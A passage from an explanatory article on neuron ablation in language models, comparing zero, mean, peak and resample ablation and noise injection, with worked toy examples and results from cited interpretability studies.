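# Mean ablation, noise injection and learned perturbations as tests of what a neuron does

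## What it means to say a neuron causes a behaviour, and how the claim is tested

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network while it runs and measuring how the network's output changes. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside such networks, use it to support claims such as "this neuron makes the model name the right city". The simplest version sets the neuron's output to zero. If the model then names the wrong city, the researcher attributes the behaviour to the neuron.

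When a network fails after one neuron is set to zero, the failure may come from the loss of whatever the neuron contributed. It may also come from the zero itself, because the later layers still compute with it and it can be a value that hardly ever occurred there in training. Researchers have therefore tried other substitutes, such as an average, a random number, a value borrowed from another input or a value found by optimisation. People tend to call these interventions "softer", a word that covers properties that do not always occur together.

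### What a neuron is in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each token position has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention heads add information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds something computed from that position alone. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits.

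An MLP neuron is one scalar inside an MLP. That scalar is the neuron's activation, and it takes a new value for every input and every token. It multiplies a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds the sum of all these products to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

Training fixes the vectors $w_j$, and only the activations $a_j$ change from one input to the next, so intervening on a neuron means overwriting a single number. Some studies use "neuron" more broadly. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also counts coordinates inside attention heads as neurons.

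Llama, Gemma and OLMo use a gated kind of MLP, which matters for what zero means. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron with two input vectors, a gate vector and a linear one:

$$a(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream, and Swish is a function that is close to its input when the input is large and positive, is close to zero when the input is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. Suppose the gate product is 2, so that Swish gives 1.76, and the linear product is 1.5. The activation is then 2.64, and the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector to the stream. If the linear product is −1.5 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. With a gate product of −1 and a linear product of 1.5,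 the activation is about −0.4. A gated neuron can therefore add a large multiple of its output vector or subtract one, and zero activation lies between these extremes.

### Four claims behind the word "causes"

The weakest claim is that a neuron responds to X, meaning that its activation differs between inputs with X and inputs without it. Recording activations is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses the difference. Inferring a neuron's meaning from its output vector has the same weakness. Ahmad and colleagues found components that promote words for truth or falsity but contribute nothing to the model's true-or-false verdicts.

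A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if replacing its activation makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if inserting its activation alone restores the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) test these claims with a pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity, and is called "noising" even though it involves no random noise. Copying in the other direction, called "denoising", tests sufficiency.

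They illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron uses the combination of the two words to raise the logit for "Prize". Noising any part breaks the completion, so the head, the neuron and both word embeddings all appear necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. If either of two neurons could do the job, noising them one at a time would break nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither matters.

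Most people want to know whether the neuron carries information about X that the model uses, which an ablation test may not show. A neuron whose activation is 2 on every input carries no information, but setting it to zero may well make the model fail, because training fitted all the later weights to a stream that always contains $2w$. The neuron would pass a zero-ablation test for necessity, and it is necessary in the sense that a constant term in an equation is. Conversely, a neuron with a working duplicate can carry information that the model uses on every run and still appear idle in an ablation test.

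### Direct and total effect

Ablation also mixes two routes by which a neuron can affect the output, one direct and one through later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use terms from causal inference to distinguish the total effect from the direct effect. The total effect of changing an activation is the change in the output when every later component recomputes in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the untouched run, so that the neuron's contribution reaches the logits directly through the residual stream.

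An ordinary ablation measures a neuron's total effect. Calculating its direct effect on a token's logit doesn't require a second run. The direct effect is the change in activation multiplied by the dot product of the neuron's output vector and that token's column of the unembedding matrix, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. Only components at the last token position directly affect the prediction there, because the effect of a component at an earlier position must first pass through an attention head.

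A neuron's direct and total effects can be very different. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ stands for a later component. Normally $x$ is 5 and $f$ is 0, but $f$ becomes 5 if $x$ takes any other value. Setting $x$ to 0 has a direct effect of −5, but the total effect is zero because $f$ rises by 5. Language models show a partial version of this compensation, which researchers call self-repair, so a small total effect is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

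### One zero ablation, with numbers

A toy model has a two-word vocabulary, Rome and Paris. We give it two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The neuron we are studying is in the last layer, so its direct and total effects are the same if we ignore the final normalisation. Each unit of its activation adds 1 to the Rome logit and subtracts 1 from the Paris logit. Its activation is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 on the Louvre prompt. The rest of the model contributes 0 to the Rome logit and 4 to the Paris logit on both prompts.

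The untouched model gives the Colosseum prompt logits of 3 for Rome and 1 for Paris, which makes Rome 88% likely. For the Louvre the logits are 1 and 3, and Paris is 88% likely. To ablate the neuron, run the model on the same prompt again, compute everything up to the neuron as usual, write 0 over its activation, and let the rest of the computation go on from there. Both prompts now end in logits of 0 for Rome and 4 for Paris. How large the effect looks depends on the readout:

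| Readout | Colosseum prompt, before → after | Louvre prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (right answer minus wrong) | 2 → −4 | 2 → 4 |
| Accuracy | right → wrong | right → right |
| Loss (−ln of the right answer's probability) | 0.13 → 4.02 | 0.13 → 0.02 |
| Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) | 1.14 → 55.6 | 1.14 → 1.02 |
| KL divergence from the untouched model | 0 → 3.18 | 0 → 0.13 |

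Accuracy doesn't change until the order of the answers flips. Logit difference changes smoothly, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives one reason for using it, which is that subtraction cancels anything that raises both answers equally. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole probability distribution before and after the ablation, and it needs no correct answer. On the Louvre prompt, the ablation leaves the model as good as before or improves it by every measure that refers to the right answer, but the KL divergence shows that the model's behaviour has changed.

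Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) measure a component's importance by scoring the ablated model against the full model's predictions. They call the increase in expected loss the ablation loss gap. The full model has zero divergence from its own predictions, so the gap cannot be negative. In the example, the gap averages 1.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over the two prompts.

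### Why zero is an arbitrary value

Someone who ran only this experiment would wrongly conclude that the model needs the neuron for Rome but not for Paris. The neuron has the same effect on both prompts, tipping the answer to Rome when its activation is above 2 and to Paris when it is below 2. Setting the activation to 2 leaves the model evenly split on both prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.33 on each. Zero is further into the Paris range than even the neuron's activation on the Louvre prompt.

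Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model component, though it uses zero in its main experiments. How much this matters depends on the model. In older MLPs with the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into 0, activations are often zero anyway. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that average activations are within about a ten-thousandth of zero in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but often differ significantly from zero in GPT-2. The shift in the Colosseum example is therefore a realistic worry for some networks and a minor one for others.

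Setting a neuron's activation to zero does amount to removing its information in one case, when the network was trained with dropout. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to cope with a zero as missing information. Li and Janson see two drawbacks. Retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study, and dropout rewards the network for spreading the same computation over many components.

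### Deletion, spoofing and off-distribution activations

Li and Janson split the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from information that the replacement introduces, which may make the input look like a different one or contradict what the remaining components carry.

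Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that decides between them. If the component's information disappeared, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, at a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both operations remove the same information about the current input, but the second also supplies false information, which is called spoofing and accounts for the whole difference in loss. Spoofing can also create a contradiction. If the activation of a neuron that marks text as French is copied into an English sentence in which every other component marks English, later layers receive a combination they were not trained to handle.

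In the Colosseum example, deletion accounts for 0.33 of the 1.65 nats, on the reasoning that no constant does less harm than 2. The other 1.3 nats come from choosing zero as the constant.

The more usual complaint is that zero ablation takes a network off-distribution, outside the range or combinations of activations that real inputs produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot answers, describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the complaint to replacing activations with averages. The complaint is fair, but it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. As Li and Janson argue, the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron produces a combination that no real input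 would. Many of those combinations are harmless because the later layers compute much the same thing from them. Even a value well inside the normal range can do great harm, as the classifier shows.

### Fixing, drawing at random, and disturbing

In the older literature on causal inference, Eberhardt and Scheines (2006, *Interventions and Causal Inference*) distinguish "hard" interventions from "soft" ones. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes and sets its value or distribution. In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so a patient's age no longer affects it. A soft intervention changes the variable while its usual causes continue to act. Their example is paying people an extra $10,000 a year, which raises their income but leaves it still dependent on education and family background.

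By this standard, setting a neuron to its average is as hard an intervention as setting it to zero, because both fix the neuron at a constant. Drawing its value from a randomly chosen other input is also hard, since the current input has no influence on the draw. Adding a random number to the activation is soft, because the original value is still in the sum. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms differently. It reserves "hard" for constants and calls an intervention soft when it replaces the function that normally computes the variable with any other function.

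Medical researchers value hard interventions because they break the influence of unmeasured common causes. That reason doesn't apply to a neural network, where the experimenter knows every connection and weight. It still matters how much the replacement reveals about the current input. Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial when it may depend on it. Even a total ablation can leave useful information in place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with its average over a set of similar prompts removes what varies across the set but keeps what all the prompts share, such as their grammar. Replacing the activation with zero removes both.

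### Three meanings of "softer"

A "softer" intervention can mean one that keeps activations closer to their normal values, removes less information, or damages the output less. The example of the Colosseum neuron is enough to distinguish these three meanings.

Replacing the neuron's activation with its average, 2, removes all information about the prompt and gives an ablation loss gap of 0.33 nats, although the neuron never takes that value on either prompt. Drawing the replacement at random from the neuron's two real values, 1 and 3, removes just as much information, but the gap more than doubles, to 0.76 nats. Adding or subtracting 3 with equal probability removes no information, because the activation becomes 6 or 0 on the Colosseum prompt and 4 or −2 on the Louvre prompt, so its value still identifies the prompt. Yet the gap is 1.88 nats, larger than the gap from zero ablation.

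Results from real networks are no clearer. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used only zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. Anyone who calls a method gentle should therefore say in what respect. The table lists what each method inserts, what it leaves in place, and what must be true of the baseline for the apparent conclusion to hold.

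| Intervention | What replaces the activation | Information left about the current input | Assumption about the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | None (total) | Zero works downstream as the absence of a signal |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference distribution, the chosen set of inputs | None (total) | The average is neutral, and the set of inputs suits the claim |
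| Resample ablation | The neuron's value on a randomly drawn other input | None (total) | A value that is real elsewhere does not mislead here |
| Substituted noise | A random number from a chosen distribution | None, if the distribution ignores the input (total) | The distribution resembles the neuron's own |
| Added noise | The original activation plus a random number | Some or all of it (partial) | The size of the disturbance suits the neuron's normal range |
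| Noise on the model's input | The neuron's value after random changes to the token embeddings | Some (partial) | The noise wipes out the feature under study and little else |
| Counterfactual ablation | The neuron's value on a paired prompt that differs in one feature | Whatever the two prompts share (partial) | The pair differs in that feature alone |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the model least, found by training | None (total) | The least harmful constant comes closest to pure deletion |
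| Learned perturbation | A change whose place, size or direction an optimiser finds | Depends on what the optimiser may alter | The training objective captures the behaviour and gives no credit for breaking the model in some unrelated way |

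## Mean ablation: replacing a neuron's value with its average

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the average of its activations over a chosen set of inputs. The researcher first runs the untouched model on $N$ reference inputs, records the neuron's activation on each, and stores the average:

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i)$$

On a test input, the researcher then writes $\bar a_j$ over the activation where a zero ablation would write 0. The MLP's output changes by

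$$(\bar a_j - a_j(x))\, w_j$$

which averages to zero over the reference inputs. Zero ablation changes the output by $-a_j(x)\,w_j$, which is the same change plus a constant shift of $-\bar a_j w_j$. Mean ablation therefore has no effect when a neuron's activation is the same on every input, which is as it should be. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, describe mean ablation as swapping a component for a bias term, a fixed vector that the model adds whatever the input is.

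### Averaging over token positions

A neuron's activation changes from token to token, so researchers must decide how to handle positions when computing the average. Pooling all positions gives one number per neuron. This is simple, but it erases any difference between what the neuron does early and late in a text, and the huge activations that some models produce at the first token can dominate the average. Li and Janson needed one average for all positions as a starting point for a search, and they left out the first nine positions because early positions can behave unusually.

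The alternative is one average per position:

$$\bar a_{j,t} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i:\,\text{length}(x_i)\ge t} a_j(x_i, t)$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of reference prompts with at least $t$ tokens. Position-wise averages suit prompts built from a template, in which the fifth token is always the same sort of word, but they can fail when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples to compute these averages for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, and still found that information leaked at late positions. If only one prompt has a 21st token, the average at position 21 is that prompt's own activation. Ablating the component on that prompt then changes nothing at its last token, where the model predicts the next word.

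To fix this, they find the length $m$ of the shortest prompt, pool all activations from position $m$ onwards into one average, and use that average at each of those positions. The beginning-of-text token doesn't need this fix. It is the same in every prompt and nothing precedes it, so its average activation equals its actual one and mean ablation doesn't change it. Li and Janson had to exempt it from zero ablation by hand.

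### The reference inputs decide what the ablation removes

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common, so different reference sets turn the same procedure into different experiments. The Colosseum neuron from the previous section has an activation of 3 on prompts about Rome and 1 on prompts about Paris. Suppose that its average over general text, most of which mentions neither city, is 0.2. The untouched model gives the right answer 88% of the time on both prompts. After mean ablation, the probabilities depend on where the average came from:

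| Reference inputs | Average | Probability of "Rome" for the Colosseum | Probability of "Paris" for the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.2 | 3% | 97% |
| Prompts about both cities | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Prompts about Rome only | 3 | 88% | 12% |

Replacing the neuron's value with its average over general text is almost the same as zero ablation here, and has the same fault of pushing both answers towards Paris. An average over prompts about Rome has no effect on those prompts, so a researcher who tested only on them would conclude that the neuron does nothing. Only an average over the balanced set tests whether the neuron helps the model tell the two cities apart.

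General text is still the right choice for a broader question, such as whether a neuron matters to a model's overall performance. Averaging over prompts from the task itself holds the task's format constant. A third option is to average over altered prompts, which keep the format but lack the feature under study. Researchers have used all three, and the third is common in work on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts preserves any signal that only marks that a name is repeated. An average over altered prompts with three different names removes that signal too.

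For single components, the difference between these two averages can be small. Li and Janson ablated the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. The ablation loss gap averaged 0.0405 with means over the task prompts and 0.0412 with means over altered prompts, against 0.0584 for zero ablation. They also ranked the components by importance under each method. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which uses activations from a matched prompt with different names, was about 0.83 for both kinds of mean and 0.59 for zero ablation.

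The number of reference prompts also affects the result. Miller and colleagues re-examined a published circuit for IOI, a small set of components that supposedly performs the task. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. The original study averaged over about seven altered prompts per sentence template and reported that 87% remained. Miller and colleagues found that this percentage rises steadily as the set of altered prompts grows, probably because an average over seven prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them.

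They also show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. Their example is a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Its weights were compiled from a written program instead of learned from data. The only information the program uses from one connection is each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this position signal, so the connection seems essential. Inserting values from another input leaves the signal intact, so the connection seems irrelevant. A position-wise average would also leave it intact. Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this model because the researchers scored them against the circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when scored against the circuit for the ablation actually used.

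Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want an IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation to those who take that step as given. I think any claim that mean ablation of a neuron broke a behaviour should likewise specify which inputs were used to compute the mean.

### A neuron that is usually silent

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the other 10%. Its average is 1, a value it never takes. The two ablations then disturb it in different ways:

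| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs disturbed | 10% | 100% |
| Change when the neuron is silent | 0 | +1 |
| Change when the neuron fires | −10 | −9 |
| Average size of the change | 1 | 1.8 |
| Average squared change | 10 | 9 |

Which of them is milder depends on how the harm grows with the size of the change. For any constant $c$, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \text{Var}(a) + (\bar a - c)^2$$

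and this is smallest when $c$ is the mean. Li and Janson state when that makes the mean the least harmful constant. The loss must be the squared distance between the ablated and the original output, and the output must depend on the activation linearly, with a slope that is independent of the activation. They add that most models are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

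If the harm grows in proportion to the change instead, zero ablation does less harm than mean ablation when the neuron fires on fewer than half of the inputs. For a neuron that fires at strength $h$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, zero ablation changes the activation by $ph$ on average, and mean ablation changes it by $2p(1-p)h$. Thresholds in later layers can make either method more harmful. Suppose the neuron's mean activation is 1. If a later neuron responds to any activation above 0.5, mean ablation makes it respond on every input. If its threshold is 2, an activation of 1 affects it no differently than an activation of 0.

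Zero ablation has a clearer advantage in tests for side effects. Suppose the neuron fires on French text, and the claim is that it matters only for French. Zero ablation doesn't change the model's behaviour on English text, whereas mean ablation adds a faint French signal to every English sentence. Averaging over French prompts alone would be worse, because the mean would be 10 and the ablation would add the signal at full strength.

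### An early result in favour of zero

The best-known evidence against using the mean comes from image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units than networks that generalise. They compared two ways of switching units off in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Each unit was a whole feature map, the grid of activations produced by applying one filter across an image. They ablated more and more feature maps and recorded how accuracy fell.

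Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their mean over the training set, and they used zero in all their other ablation experiments. They gave no explanation beyond the general warning that a value far from a unit's usual range would probably hurt performance. They also noted that researchers who prune networks set units to zero.

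Zeroing may have been milder because these networks used ReLU, which outputs exact zeros. As with the sparse neuron, zero may well have been a common value and the mean a rare one. Morcos and colleagues also averaged each element of a feature map separately over the training images, which gives a grid of values that no single image would produce. They did not test either explanation. They also removed many feature maps together, so their comparison does not establish that zeroing is milder for one neuron in a language model.

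### Peak ablation in attention heads

A neuron may never take its mean value, so an obvious alternative is to replace its activation with its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), call this peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the bin that contains the most activations.

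Their neurons are inside attention heads, not MLPs. A head computes a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to, and the neurons are the coordinates of that sum before the head's output matrix maps it into the residual stream. No activation function skews these values towards positive numbers. Most of these neurons had a roughly bell-shaped or double-exponential distribution centred on zero. A minority did not, including one in RoBERTa with two peaks, both away from zero.

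Pochinkov and colleagues propose that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and departs from it when the input contains features the neuron responds to. If so, replacing the activation with any constant does the same harm by removing information, plus further harm that grows with the constant's distance from the default. The default would therefore be the least damaging constant. The two kinds of harm resemble deletion and spoofing.

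They tested four models. OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B predict the next token, RoBERTa Large fills in masked words, and ViT Base classifies images. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none remained, and repeated this with three random seeds. The test data were 100,000 tokens from The Pile, a large text collection, and 1,000 images from ImageNet. Besides peak, mean and zero ablation, they tried "resampling", which replaces a neuron's activation with one from the model's activations on a different input. For the language models this input was random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT, and for ViT it was random pixels. Each cell below gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, then cross-entropy loss. The resampling rows give the best accuracy and the best loss from any of these inputs, selected separately.

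| Neurons ablated | Method | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1 / 2.24 | 60.1 / 1.89 | 73.0 / 3.75 | 80.3 / 0.77 |
| 50% | Peak | 44.5 / 2.93 | 51.3 / 2.35 | 52.6 / 5.00 | 47.7 / 2.52 |
| 50% | Mean | 42.4 / 3.09 | 49.7 / 2.43 | 51.1 / 5.19 | 48.7 / 2.47 |
| 50% | Zero | 41.8 / 3.19 | 48.0 / 2.49 | 48.7 / 5.33 | 48.7 / 2.46 |
| 50% | Best resampling | 29.9 / 4.26 | 27.0 / 4.52 | 24.8 / 7.85 | 39.3 / 3.22 |
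| 90% | Peak | 12.8 / 6.33 | 11.7 / 6.45 | 6.4 / 13.53 | 0.2 / 7.10 |
| 90% | Mean | 12.6 / 6.35 | 10.8 / 6.87 | 10.5 / 13.31 | 0.2 / 7.07 |
| 90% | Zero | 11.1 / 6.90 | 9.5 / 6.75 | 11.2 / 12.99 | 0.5 / 6.99 |
| 90% | Best resampling | 7.4 / 7.80 | 7.4 / 7.25 | 7.6 / 11.32 | 0.4 / 7.13 |

Peak ablation did the least harm in OPT and Mistral at both the 50% and 90% levels, and in RoBERTa at 50%. In RoBERTa at 90%, zero ablation kept the most accuracy, but resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss, and peak ablation was worse than both zero and mean ablation. In ViT, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable, and the choice of neurons mattered far more than the choice of constant.

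The gaps between the three constants are mostly small. With half of OPT's neurons ablated, peak ablation kept about 2 percentage points more accuracy than mean ablation, but the results for mean ablation varied by about 1.8 points across seeds. The difference in Mistral is more convincing, at 1.6 points with a variation of 0.7. Resampling did much more damage than any constant in most cases, but the activations came from random characters and random pixels. These are unusual inputs, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary text.

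Peak ablation also works poorly on a neuron with two peaks. The Colosseum neuron's value is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, so the peak would have to be one of the two. Setting the neuron to either value makes the model treat both prompts as about the same city, and the ablation loss gap is more than twice as large as with mean ablation. For the usually silent neuron, the peak is 0, so peak ablation is the same as zero ablation.

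### Later comparisons of zero and mean

Later work on language models has not consistently favoured either zero or the mean. García-Carrasco and colleagues used both ablations to reduce GPT-2 small to the parts it needs to predict the third letter of an acronym. Starting from the last layer, they ablated each component in turn and deleted it if the KL divergence from the original model rose by less than a threshold. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, although only two attention heads remained alongside the MLPs. They attribute the difference to zero ablation pushing later components off-distribution. Their result is the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found, and it comes from a network where averages are often far from zero.

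In other experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation has mattered less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero-ablating these heads lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation and reports the same conclusions, including that ablating a task's own set of MLP neurons hurts that task far more than ablating another task's set.

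Mean and zero ablation can also agree closely because of how the researchers define the mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast and measures how ablating them affects the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Mistral and three other models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. But the mean was a single number, pooled over all units in all layers at the last token of grammatical sentences. That number is almost exactly zero in the first five models, so the two ablations were nearly the same there, even though an individual unit's own average could still have been far from zero. Mean ablation also lowered performance by 7.88% for the selected units and by 5.82% for random ones, which is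 a small difference to support a claim about the selected units in particular.

None of these comparisons ablates MLP neurons one at a time with each neuron's own average, although testing most claims about a named neuron requires this. Until someone does that at scale, it makes sense to look at the neuron's distribution before choosing a constant. If the average is close to zero compared with the neuron's normal spread, the choice will rarely matter. Otherwise, zero is closer to normal behaviour for a neuron that is silent on most inputs, and the mean is closer for one that fluctuates around a nonzero value. Even then, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, replacing a neuron's value with its dataset average changes it by a different amount on each prompt.

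### Averages that do not fit together

Replacing many neurons' values with their averages at once can produce a combination that never occurs on real text, even when each value is within its neuron's normal range. Checking neurons one at a time won't reveal this. Suppose neuron A is at 10 on French text and 0 on English text, neuron B is the reverse, and the reference set is half French and half English. Both averages are 5, so mean ablation sets the pair to (5, 5), but every real text puts one neuron at 10 and the other at 0.

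Suppose two later neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(A - B)$ and $\text{ReLU}(B - A)$. On French text they output 10 and 0, and on English text 0 and 10. With A and B at their averages, both output 0, even though each neuron's average output is 5. The average input to a nonlinear layer therefore need not produce that layer's average output. Here, the layers that follow receive outputs that indicate neither French nor English, a case they never had to handle in training.

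Averaging also shrinks the layer's activation vector. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 neurons of the usually silent kind fire at strength 10 on any given input. Their activation vector has length $\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$. Replacing every activation with its average of 1 reduces the length to $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. If the neurons' output vectors are of equal length and at right angles to one another, the layer's contribution to the residual stream shrinks by the same factor. The next normalisation step rescales the whole stream, so other components' contributions become relatively stronger. A large effect from mean-ablating a whole group may therefore come partly from this shrinkage and from impossible combinations such as (5, 5). Copying the whole group's activations from one real input keeps them consistent with one another, but they may be inconsistent with activations in the rest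 of the model.

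## Noise injection: adding randomness or substituting a random value

Researchers use the word "noise" for three procedures. The first adds a random number to a neuron's activation. The second adds random numbers to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input before the first layer, and the disturbance spreads through the model. The third replaces the activation with a value the neuron took on another input, so only the choice of input is random. These procedures remove different amounts of information and require different readouts.

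### How much information survives noise on a neuron

Adding noise turns the activation $a(x)$ into $a(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. How much the noisy value still reveals about the original depends on how $\sigma$ compares with the neuron's own spread across inputs. If the activation is also normally distributed, the amount in bits is

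$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is an upper limit for an activation with the same variance and any other distribution. The table gives the result for several noise levels, and the share of noisy activations that fall more than three of the neuron's noise-free standard deviations from its mean. Without noise, that share is 0.3%.

| Noise, in units of the neuron's own standard deviation | Bits left | Share of extreme activations |
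|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 77% |

Added noise therefore cannot remove a neuron's information while keeping its activations normal. Noise that matches the neuron's spread leaves half a bit, and noise that removes nearly all the information puts a third of the activations in a range that later layers almost never receive. Replacing the activation with a random number from a normal distribution with the neuron's mean and variance leaves 0 bits without widening the spread. This replacement produces an average squared change of twice the neuron's variance, compared with one times the variance for mean ablation and nine times for added noise at three standard deviations.

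Adding noise to a neuron with constant activation removes no information, but it still disrupts any later layer that relies on the constant. The harm from added noise measures how sensitive the rest of the model is to changes in the neuron's activation, not how much information the neuron provides. Some methods learn the noise level $\sigma$ for each neuron instead of setting it by hand.

### An average that hides the damage

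Suppose that a readout $f$ is a smooth function of the neuron's activation. For small noise,

$$f(a+\varepsilon) \approx f(a) + f'(a)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(a)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Averaging over many draws removes the middle term, because $\varepsilon$ is zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(a+\varepsilon) \approx f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(a)\,\sigma^2$$

A linear readout has a second derivative of zero, so noise of any size leaves its average exactly unchanged. Logit difference is a linear function of a last-layer neuron's activation if the final normalisation is held fixed. A researcher who adds noise to such a neuron and averages the logit difference over many draws will therefore find no effect, even if the neuron determines every answer.

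For example, suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit and the noise changes that lead with a standard deviation of 1. The average lead is still 1, but the lead is negative in about 16% of draws, so accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. With a two-word vocabulary, the average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.41. If the noise is three times as large, the model is wrong in 37% of draws, although the average lead is still 1.

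The noise raises the average loss because the loss function is curved. In the two-word case, its second derivative with respect to the lead is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. This is about 0.2 in the example but only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure, so the same small noise raises the loss about twenty times as much on the less certain prompt. When two groups of prompts are compared, a difference in the model's confidence can therefore look like a difference in what the neuron does.

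The average logit difference is a poor measure here, although logit difference is the usual recommendation for patching experiments. Logit difference is still useful if the researcher reports how widely it varies or how often it changes sign. One draw is not enough, because in the example it shifts the lead by as much as the lead itself. Ten draws estimate the 16% error rate with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 330 draws. The information formula is a reason to set the noise scale separately for each neuron, in units of that neuron's spread, and to try several levels.

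### Noise on "skill neurons"

A neuron's activation can predict the right answer even if the neuron plays no part in producing it. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested whether such neurons matter by adding noise. They studied the MLP neurons of RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on seven classification tasks covering sentiment, topic and the logical relation between two sentences.

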